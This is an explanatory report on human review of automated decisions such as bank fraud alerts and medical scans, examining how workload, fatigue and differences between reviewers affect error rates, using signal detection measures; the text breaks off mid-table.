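# Human review of automated decisions under rising workload: reviewer error, uneven expertise and the case for keeping humans in the loop

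## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and why is the reviewer's workload rising?

Many organisations let software make or propose decisions about people, such as who may open a bank account or which hospital scan needs urgent attention. An organisation keeps a human in the loop when a person must or can check such a decision before it takes effect. That person, the reviewer, may be a fraud analyst, a radiologist, a caseworker, a content moderator, or an engineer who approves the next action of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own).

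Scholars use the phrase "human in the loop" more loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding. It defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and effectiveness as how much this reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, signing off on every decision is ineffective unless it makes some harm rarer or milder. The paper's most ambitious goal is complementarity, where people and machine together do better than either alone, which is only possible if they err on different cases.

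### A bank and its analysts

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications for new accounts in a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and a model gives each application a fraud score. Suppose also that the model is as accurate as the classifier in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which was trained on synthetic data that imitate a real bank's applications. With the alert level set to flag 5% of legitimate applicants, that classifier flagged 57.9% of the frauds. At those rates, the bank gets 553 alerts, of which 58 are frauds and 495 are honest customers. The other 42 frauds score too low to raise an alert. The model's sensitivity, the share of true problems it flags, is 58%, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it passes, is 95%.

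Review time is harder to estimate. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case and a mean of a little over seven, because slow cases raise the average. No public source supports this assumption, according to the documentation, but it is adequate for rough estimates.

Requiring an analyst to approve every decision would take the bank about 1,200 hours a month, or seven to eight full-time people working without pause. It also tempts reviewers to redo the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by trying to re-grade every answer and compare their marks with the AI's. All four workshop groups later judged that goal out of reach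 and proposed checking a subset instead. A workshop of twelve people is weak evidence about professional reviewers, but nobody could re-grade every answer in the time given.

More commonly, a bank has its analysts review only alerts, which are the applications with the highest scores. These are often assigned to analysts at random, and the software accepts the rest. This cuts the work to about 66 hours. Analysts can still clear honest customers who were wrongly flagged, but they never see the 42 low-scoring frauds, because the software accepts those applications without review.

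Under deferral, the software rejects applications that look plainly fraudulent, accepts those that look plainly honest, and passes only the doubtful ones to a person. The simplest version, rejection learning, passes on any case where the model's uncertainty exceeds a set limit. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe the main objection to it, that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the analyst. Learning to defer addresses this by also estimating how likely a given person is to be right. But if one analyst outperforms the model and every colleague, a method with no limit on workload will send that analyst every case.

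Deferral also depends on the software detecting when its output is uncertain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists the belief that it will among common false assumptions about oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits reliably, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody built a mechanism for handing the case to a reviewer.

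For decisions with serious consequences, the bank might have two analysts judge each application without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settle any disagreement. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends independent checks by more than one person, and a documented way to break ties, where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Doing this for all 553 alerts would double the review time to about 132 hours, before any tie-breaks. An analyst who has already seen a colleague's verdict is deciding whether to approve it, which is a different and easier task than judging the application independently.

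Finally, the bank can let decisions take effect and audit a sample later. The example in the same checklist is 10% of decision logs, and the sample should include a mix of outcomes. A tenth of the bank's 9,447 automatic acceptances is about 945 files, which would take some 113 hours to review and contain around four of the 42 missed frauds. The audit would catch few fraudsters for the work involved, but it is hard to replace as a way of learning how many frauds the model misses, because nobody otherwise looks at those files. Strictly speaking, an audit leaves the human outside the loop, since the account is already open. Gaube and colleagues classify such work as systemic oversight, which aims to repair or retrain the system, and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which stops a single bad output.

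### What the analyst gets right and wrong

At the bank that reviews only alerts, the model provisionally rejects all 553 applications. It is wrong about 495 of them and right about 58. The analyst's catch rate is the share of wrong machine decisions that the analyst corrects, here by approving honest customers. A wrong override is a correct machine decision that the analyst overturns, here by approving a fraudster.

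These numbers depend on the analyst's skill at telling fraudulent files from honest ones and on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the analyst wants before rejecting a file. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, treats these separately. It assumes that each file produces some level of suspicion in the analyst's mind, and that the analyst rejects any file whose level exceeds the threshold. Fraudulent files produce more suspicion on average, but some honest files produce more than some fraudulent ones.

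Let H be the share of frauds that the analyst rejects and F the share of honest applications that the analyst rejects. Let z convert a share into a distance, in standard deviations, along the normal curve. The standard formulas, as *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* sets them out, are then:

- skill: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

An analyst with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) has an H of 84% and an F of 16%. If customers complain about refusals and the analyst becomes more reluctant to reject, c might rise to 0.5. H would then fall to 69% and F to 7%, while d′ would still be 2.

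| What happens to the 553 alerts | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, analyst rejects | 49 | 40 |
| Fraud, analyst accepts (wrong override) | 9 | 18 |
| Honest, analyst accepts (machine error caught) | 416 | 462 |
| Honest, analyst rejects (machine error stands) | 79 | 33 |

The analyst now rejects 73 applications instead of 128. Wrong overrides have doubled, and the catch rate has risen from 84% to 93%. The analyst is just as good as before at telling fraudulent applications from honest ones, but a manager who counts only the frauds stopped will see a fall from 49 to 40 and may conclude that the analyst is tired or careless. Whether the change is bad depends on how much harm a fraud does compared with turning away an honest customer, who may be left without a bank account or credit. The same trade-off occurs in medicine. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*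 explains that a family doctor who wants stronger evidence before referring a patient for suspected cancer will make fewer needless referrals but miss more patients who needed one.

In practice, d′ can suggest that reviewers have lost skill when they have only moved their threshold. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports an experiment in which airport screeners were told to flag bags more readily. They did, and their d′ fell, but a related measure that does not assume suspicion varies equally among dangerous and harmless bags showed no significant change. Readers therefore need to check which measure supports a claim that reviewers "got worse".

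The catch rate can also mislead. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to people who oversee AI. The signal is then the machine's error, which may or may not involve fraud. In the alert queue every machine error is an honest customer, so the catch rate equals the analyst's specificity for fraud. Across the whole bank the model makes 537 wrong decisions, made up of 495 false alerts and 42 missed frauds. At the neutral threshold the analyst corrects 416 of them, a respectable-sounding 77%, but all 416 are false alerts and none are missed frauds.

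### The parts of workload

An analyst can be overworked by having too many cases per hour or per shift, working too many hours, or going too long without a break. These often rise together, but they don't have to. If one analyst clears 48 alerts in six hours and another clears 48 in eight, they have the same total for the shift, but the first handles eight an hour and the second six. Their totals also don't show whether either took a break.

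The remedies therefore differ, and the EDPS checklist lists a maximum quota per shift separately from "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. A quota doesn't help a reviewer who works through it without a pause, and someone who gets breaks can still face a target of fifteen cases an hour.

Simulations also rely on assumptions about how workload affects people, and these are easy to overlook. In *PixSim*, the analysts' accuracy depends on the type of fraud but not on the length of the queue, so overload shows up only as delay. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), accuracy depends on how much work a person has already done. It rises during a warm-up, peaks and then declines. The model leaves out short-term recovery, so a short break does not restore accuracy. The evidence on real error rates differs between aspects of workload.

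The difference between throughput and review capacity also matters for planning. Review capacity is the number of cases a reviewer can handle in a period at an acceptable accuracy, so an analyst who doubles their pace by skimming raises throughput but may not raise capacity.

### Why there is more to check

The bank can score another application for almost nothing, but an analyst needs seven minutes to check another alert. If applications double and the alert level stays the same, alerts and review work both double, with alerts rising to about 1,100. The bank can hire more analysts, or it can raise the alert level and let more frauds through unseen. If it does neither, the analysts work faster or the queue grows. In one *PixSim* scenario, three analysts receive enough alerts to fully occupy five. About two-fifths of the work is left undone, and an alert that waits past its window expires.

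AI that writes text has brought the same imbalance to offices that never had an alert queue. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a subject expert then spends hours correcting. By their account, the writer once did about 80% of the total work and the reviewer 20%, and the shares have now more than reversed. The evidence is a panel discussion with people from industry, and the percentages alone don't show that reviewers are working longer. If a draft once took 80 hours to write and 20 to review, and writing now takes five, the reviewer's share rises to 80% with no extra hours of reviewing. The reviewer's workload grows when more drafts arrive or each one needs more repair. Tate and Yang report both, along with experts who sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

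Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in Science* that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages. They combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

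Much of that downstream work is laboratory experiment and data collection, so these two figures are more about testing ideas than checking a machine's answers. The survey also measured checking directly. Scientists who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Of these scientists, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week, so they still save time overall. But the survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI, and many of the researchers who ran it work for Google, which sells the tools.

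The amount of checking a result needs varies greatly with the kind of result and the expertise involved. A formal checker can verify a mathematical proof, while a predicted protein function may need months of lab work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. Some of the other two-thirds were surely checked outside the chat, but nobody knows how many. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the extra review work falls mainly on the people who are hardest to replace.

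AI agents could widen the gap further, since an agent can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to plan for. It presents this as a risk and gives no measured rate.

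Because people tire and make mistakes, designers of deferral methods, such as the one in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, aim to give reviewers fewer and better chosen cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes critics who distrust human review altogether because of the same weaknesses, since it relies on people to catch the mistakes of a machine that was meant to overcome their imperfections.

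## Do reviewers make more errors as their workload rises?

Critics of human review often assume that overworked people make more mistakes. The evidence supports this when reviewers handle more cases in a shift, although the effect is smaller than the best-known comparisons suggest. The evidence is weaker that mistakes increase during long stretches without a break, at least where reviewers set their own pace, and weaker still that decisions get worse merely because many others came before them. Most of the good studies come from radiology, because hospitals record who read each scan and when, and a second reading or later diagnosis often reveals mistakes.

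### Cases per shift

The largest study of case volume, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), covers 2,922,377 examinations at a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Later review found 4,294 major discrepancies (0.15%), which are serious errors in the first reading. Shifts with at least one major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

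In *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern among specialists in brain and spine scans at an American teaching hospital. The specialists averaged 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. In the Netherlands, Ömer Kasalak and colleagues compared each radiologist's workload with that person's own average. Workload was about 121% of that average on the days when the 49 errors in their sample occurred, according to Radiology Business' *Diagnostic errors occur mostly when radiologists exceed their average daily production*.

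These comparisons share a flaw. Suppose one of the bank's analysts gets 40 alerts on half of all shifts and 80 on the other half, and makes a mistake on one alert in a thousand however busy the shift is. A mistake is then about twice as likely on an 80-alert shift because the analyst has twice as many chances to make one. Shifts average 60 alerts overall, but those with a mistake average about 67. A manager who compared the two averages might conclude that busy shifts make the analyst careless, although the analyst is equally accurate on both kinds of shift.

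More generally, let the number of cases per shift have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let every case carry the same small chance of error. The expected number of cases on shifts with an error is then:

- μ + σ²/μ

This spurious gap grows as volume varies more from shift to shift. If the standard deviation of volume is 46% of the mean, shifts with an error will be 21% busier than average (0.46² ≈ 0.21), which is the gap Kasalak found.

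| Study | Normal volume | Expected on error shifts at a constant error rate | Observed on error shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | 67.6 (σ = 60.2) | about 121 | 119 |
| Ivanovic and colleagues | 34.1 (σ = 18.6) | about 44 | 46.6 |
| Kasalak and colleagues | 100% | 121% if σ = 46% | 121% |

A constant error rate explains the whole gap in the teleradiology data and at least four-fifths of the gap at the American hospital. Kasalak's result is harder to judge without knowing how much each radiologist's workload varies from day to day, but a standard deviation of 46% of the mean is plausible. At the American hospital it was 55%, although that figure also includes differences between radiologists. This doesn't prove that volume is harmless. For example, if the best radiologists also read the fastest, they would have the longest lists and the fewest errors per scan, which would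 hide any harm from volume.

A better method is to compare examinations instead of shifts. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, matched most of 564 examinations with an error to two error-free examinations of the same type by the same radiologist. The examinations with an error came from shifts averaging 50.0 examinations, and the error-free ones from shifts averaging 45.4. The 45.4 is far above the 34.1 for error-free shifts at the same hospital, and close to what the formula predicts, because a scan picked at random is more likely to come from a busy shift. The greater number of chances for error in a busy shift can't explain the remaining gap of 4.6 examinations.

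The team found an odds ratio of 1.27 for shift volume after adjusting for reading time, weekend work, trainee involvement and whether the patient was an emergency or inpatient case. Because errors were rare, this means roughly a 27% higher error rate. Judging by the gap between the two averages, the 27% applies to an increase of one standard deviation, or about 23 examinations, not to each extra scan. The association held on weekdays but not at weekends, when errors were more common overall. Scans with errors also took slightly longer to read (16.3 minutes against 14.8), probably because hard scans take longer, so a quick reading is not necessarily careless.

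Volume may also affect some errors more than others. In the comparison of shifts, radiologists averaged 49.5 examinations on shifts where they missed a finding and 43.3 on shifts where they saw one but misinterpreted it. The flaw largely doesn't affect this comparison, because a busy shift offers more chances to make either kind of mistake. The difference suggests that busy radiologists mainly overlook findings rather than misinterpret them.

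The most direct evidence is the error rate per examination. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) calculated this rate in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* by dividing the number of errors on shifts of each size by the number of all examinations radiologists read on those shifts.

| Examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 11 to 24 | 1.59 |
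| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The last row covers few shifts, and its difference from the first could easily be due to chance. When the team divided the shifts into three groups, the rate was 1.34 for shifts of 19 or fewer examinations, 1.88 for 20 to 28 and 2.60 for 29 or more. The highest rate across both groupings is 2.26 times the lowest, which the paper wrongly describes as "226% higher". The paper also says that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%. A drop from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a 43% cut, and even that assumes that volume alone causes the difference.

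The true effect may be smaller because the team searched for the cut-off points that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. This analysis also did not adjust for other differences between quiet and busy shifts. On the other hand, busy shifts may include more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm, and the quality checks caught only a fraction of all errors. All three papers by Ivanovic's team draw on the same hospital's error database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

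Brown, Burck and Neep (2024) found no such effect in *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, which checked 1,152 written comments by Australian radiographers, the staff who take the images, against the radiologists' reports. Workload differed between shifts, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The task was different and the sample much smaller, so the study doesn't refute the American result, but it suggests that the thresholds from one neuroradiology department may not apply elsewhere.

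### Long shifts and late hours

The effect of hours worked is harder to study, because a longer shift usually contains more cases. The teleradiology study is the main source here too, but accounts of it differ. According to its abstract, errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* gives 8.97 hours as the average length of shifts with an error, against 7.98 hours for shifts without one. The second version is more plausible, because if most shifts last about eight hours, the average error can hardly come nine hours in.

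If so, the figure has the same flaw as the figures for volume. With a mean of 7.98 hours and a standard deviation of 2.63, a constant number of errors per hour would by itself produce an average of about 8.85 hours on shifts with an error. That leaves a difference of about seven minutes that tiredness might explain.

Hanna and colleagues also found significantly more errors late in shifts than early, peaking between the tenth and twelfth hours. This is better evidence of fatigue, but its strength depends on how many scans people read in those hours. A simple count of errors would understate the rise in the error rate because fewer shifts last that long, but it would overstate the rise if people read many more scans at the end of a shift. The number of consecutive days worked made no significant difference.

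The late hours of a shift may also fall late at night, particularly in teleradiology, which handles many overnight scans. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review of children's radiology, cites rates of major discrepancies for MRI and for CT scans of blood vessels of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT, the rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.

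Night work doesn't always bring more errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a study of one hospital's emergency reports, found slightly fewer corrections at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. The hospital's junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital also limits them to 12 hours in a row and gives them 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Either the slower pace or the rest could have offset any effect of working at night, and the study cannot separate their effects.

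### Time since the last break

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to a National Academies Press account. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

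The idea that vigilance falls with time on a task, known as the vigilance decrement, has shaped working rules. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) mention breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners. Yet among 608 indexed papers on the vigilance decrement, they found only four studies of people doing their real jobs.

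English breast screening allowed a large-scale test of the idea. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), normally working through each batch in the same order. If readers tire towards the end, both are tired when they read the last women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed having the second reader start from the other end. Each reader would then be fresh for different women, so the two would disagree more often, and settling those disagreements with a third opinion would lead to more cancers being found.

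*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to work through it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The numbers of disagreements and of women recalled for further tests also barely differed. The team had planned the trial to detect an extra 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

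However, the median batch covered only 35 women, which takes about 20 minutes to read at the median speed. A decline that sets in after an hour would not show up within such a batch. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, which may have made the two readings more alike.

The 2024 study used the trial's time stamps to follow readers through longer sessions, since many read several batches in a row. It covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, and counts a gap of 20 minutes without a decision as a break. The readers' sensitivity did not change significantly as they went through up to 200 women without a break. Their recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, mostly because they recalled fewer healthy women. They also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

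A different mix of women or readers is unlikely to explain the change. In the opposite-order batches, one reader started with the women the other saw last, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also appeared when the team compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it was not due to quick, decisive readers doing the longest sessions.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) followed 148 radiologists in Norway through 2.9 million readings and did find a decline in cancer detection. Radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth position in a session and 3.8 at the hundredth, while false alarms fell from 5.4% of readings to 4.6%. The team counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist reading the same case caught it, so these figures exclude cancers that both overlooked.

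The English and Norwegian results are similar. In England, the odds of detecting a cancer fell by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women. Over 100 women, that compounds to a fall of about 4%, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. The Norwegian fall was about 5%. The English result is therefore good evidence against a large fall in detection, but not against one as small as Norway's.

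### Why readers flag fewer cases as they go on

The formulas for skill (d′) and threshold (c), applied to the Norwegian estimates, show which of the two changed.

| Position in the session | Sensitivity | Specificity | Skill, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

Skill (d′) hardly changes, while the threshold for recall rises steadily. The true d′ is lower throughout, because the sensitivity figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret the English data in the same way. English readers begin a session by recalling nearly 5% of women when fewer than 1% have cancer, so many recalls are for very faint signs. A reader who becomes a little stricter first stops recalling these doubtful cases, few of which are cancers. Taylor-Phillips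 and colleagues suggest that Norwegian readers start from a point where becoming stricter means missing more cancers, although the two countries also screen different populations at different intervals.

The researchers explain the rising threshold with a theory of visual search called the multiple-decision model. In this model, a reader has one threshold for calling a suspicious area a cancer and another for giving up the search. After many normal mammograms in a row, the reader expects the next one to be normal too, and so demands more evidence and stops looking sooner. This fits the faster reading in both countries and the pattern of recalls after breaks. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, and about 4.7% when the figure also included sessions that followed shorter breaks, which may mean that a short break only partly resets their expectations.

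Whether the change does harm depends on how common the problem is. By the hundredth case, a Norwegian reader raised about 40 fewer false alarms for each extra cancer missed. When the bank's analyst became stricter, 46 more honest customers got their accounts and nine more frauds were accepted, or about five honest customers for each fraud. Fraud is far more common among the bank's alerts than cancer is among screened women, so the same drift towards leniency would let through many more frauds. A bank could measure the drift by planting cases with known answers at different points in the queue.

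The English team recommends letting readers work through several sessions of up to 200 women if they wish. The readers chose when to stop and could take a break if they felt their attention slipping. The long sessions in the data are therefore ones that readers felt able to continue, so they don't show how well a reader would do if a manager forbade breaks.

### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is a broader hypothesis than the vigilance decrement, which concerns monitoring. According to this hypothesis, people make worse decisions after making many in a row because they save effort by choosing the easy or safe option. The best-known example is Danziger and colleagues' study of Israeli parole hearings. Judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break, and the researchers interpreted refusal as the easy option for a tired judge.

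*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute that followed. Critics argued mainly that the original study overestimated the effect. An unpublished study that tested the same idea in another way found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results. The wider problem is that the order of cases is often not random. If officials schedule certain kinds of cases late in a session, decisions will change over the session even if the judges apply the same standards throughout.

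Researchers can also choose what to count as a sign of fatigue. Different studies have found that tired professionals prescribed more, operated less or sent more people to hospital, and each result can look like the easy option in hindsight. Andersson and colleagues therefore registered their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data.

Researchers studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap between 13:00 and 17:00, and callers reach whichever nurse is available. The researchers compared the two shifts during this overlap, when the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, and the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings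 and rely more on the rating they gave most often for that type of complaint. A second test compared calls just before a break with calls just after one.

Neither prediction held in either test. All four Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1.

Those ratios overstate the evidence for "no effect". A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers treat as possible beforehand, and the prior here for the change in urgency had a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Such a wide prior gives little probability to small effects, so the Bayes factor can strongly favor "no effect" even when the data fit a small one. In the comparison of overlapping shifts, morning nurses gave slightly higher urgency ratings, by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero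 to 0.10. With a prior concentrated on small effects, the Bayes factor for that comparison would be close to 1, meaning the data would barely favor either hypothesis.

The intervals are more useful because they rule out an effect on urgency of 0.2 standard deviations, the size the team designed the study to detect and only half of what an earlier study of surgeons had found. If six hours of calls affect the nurses' average ratings at all, the effect is very small. But the study didn't check whether each rating was correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average.

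In the Swedish data, nurses also gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise is weak evidence of decision fatigue, because most of the difference disappeared when fresh and tired nurses took calls at the same time of day. People call about different problems at different hours, and clinics close in the evening.

Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) use time of day as a proxy for fatigue in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*. In two million visits to Israeli army clinics, doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 08:00 and 8.0% at 16:00, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. They attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but a soldier who wakes up ill is likely to visit the clinic first thing, which would produce the same fall in sick leave without any change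 in the doctors. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections, which earlier researchers had used as a sign of fatigue, showed no consistent trend.

Outside medicine the evidence is also mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. On days when analysts issued many forecasts, they were less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. But they chose their own order and forecast important companies first, so the later forecasts differed in the companies covered as well as in how tired the analysts were. In 39,157 court hearings on whether to release people before trial, the effects of timing were small and inconsistent.

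The review treats decision fatigue as real and lists ten causes of it. It assessed the quality of the studies with a checklist for qualitative research, which includes criteria such as whether participants' voices are adequately represented. Such a checklist is poorly suited to detecting whether a large statistical study has mistaken a change in the cases for a change in the people deciding them. The review does acknowledge that several preregistered experiments failed to reproduce ego depletion. Decision fatigue derives from this older theory, which holds that self-control draws on a limited mental resource.

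### Who sets the pace

Mackworth's observers missed the clock hand's jump for good if their attention lapsed for a second. A mammogram, however, stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, so a reader whose mind wanders can look again. This difference may be the main reason the laboratory results did not carry over to breast screening.

Laboratory studies with medical images suggest the same. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments in which between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal. Readers' performance fell by far the most in the experiment where chest CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. Their sensitivity dropped by 41 percentage points over 100 scans, compared with eight points over 100 chest X-rays. Over 60 X-rays for broken bones, sensitivity hardly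 changed and specificity rose by 27 points. In sessions of only 27 women's mammograms, both measures improved.

Reviewers can therefore miss more as they go on even when targets are common. These results are also evidence against the theory that readers become less willing to flag images because they learn to expect normal cases. Under that theory, readers should become more willing to flag images when half are abnormal, but in the longer experiments they became less willing. Something else, perhaps boredom or a wish to finish, must have contributed. The 41-point fall may overstate the effect, because the CT experiment showed the scans in only a few different orders, and a run of difficult scans near the end could account for part of it.

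Airport security provides the closest test in a real workplace. In one study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose to stop earlier detected as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute rota. Among 22 screeners, detection fell little over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but fell more at a high rate. This suggests that working without a break does the most harm when people also have too little time for each case. A result from only 22 people justifies larger trials but is not yet enough to base a rule on.

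For a bank, the best-supported warning is that analysts make more errors when they handle more alerts per shift, with error rates perhaps one and a half to two times as high on busy shifts as on quiet ones. Analysts who control their own pace and breaks can probably work for an hour or two without losing skill, but their decision threshold is likely to drift. A target of fifteen alerts an hour would take that control away, so the reassuring results from breast screening would no longer apply.

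The radiology studies rarely separate pace from volume, so it is hard to say how much harm such a target would do. On shifts with an error, the teleradiologists read more examinations per hour (about 13) than on other shifts, but they also read more in total. The 2024 neuroradiology study counted 60 scans as the same workload whether they were read in six hours or twelve.

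## How much do reviewers differ, and how can their accuracy be measured?

Reviewers who do the same job can differ greatly in accuracy, and seniority is an unreliable guide to who is better, so an organisation has to measure each reviewer's accuracy. This is difficult because the right answer is often unknown, or known only for some cases, and few reviewers handle enough checked cases for a precise estimate.

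### Skill, threshold and inconsistency

In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians looked for pneumonia in the same 128 scans and were judged against a radiologist's reading. Their sensitivity ranged from 62% to 94% and their specificity from 30% to 89%. Because all ten read the same scans, these differences can't be due to some clinicians having easier cases.

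These ranges could reflect differences in the clinicians' thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia more than differences in their skill. Suppose the clinician with 94% sensitivity also had the 30% specificity, and another had 62% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The usual formulas would give skill (d′) values of 1.0 and 1.5, a moderate difference, and threshold (c) values of −1.0 and 0.5, a much larger one. The first clinician would be diagnosing pneumonia on very weak evidence.

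Judges' thresholds for pretrial release also differ widely. Some judges in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) released more than 90% of defendants before trial, while others released just 50%. Partly for this reason, young defendants who had missed court four or more times were released about as often as older defendants who had missed it once.

A reviewer can also be inconsistent, and judge the same file differently on Monday and on Thursday. Suppose an analyst's threshold wanders at random from file to file, with a standard deviation of s on the scale used for d′. The analyst's measured skill is then:

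- measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

If d′ is 2 and s is 1, the measured value is 1.4. The analyst rejects 76% of frauds instead of 84%, and 24% of honest customers instead of 16%. On a scorecard this looks just like a lack of skill. A bank can tell the two apart by showing the analyst some of the same files again a few weeks later. An analyst who misunderstands a type of fraud will repeat the same mistakes, while an erratic one will make different ones. Training should help the first analyst more, and a second look at doubtful files should help the erratic one more.

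### Separating skill from threshold

If software assigns alerts to analysts at random, every analyst gets about the same share of frauds. Let S be that share, R the share of files the analyst rejects, and M the share of all files that are frauds the analyst accepts. The analyst's hit rate H and false alarm rate F are then:

- H = 1 − M/S
- F = (R − S + M) / (1 − S)

In the table, three analysts review the bank's 553 alerts, of which 58 are frauds. As in the earlier example, A and B are equally skilled but use different thresholds. C is less skilled.

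| Analyst | Skill, d′ | Threshold, c | Files rejected | Frauds accepted |
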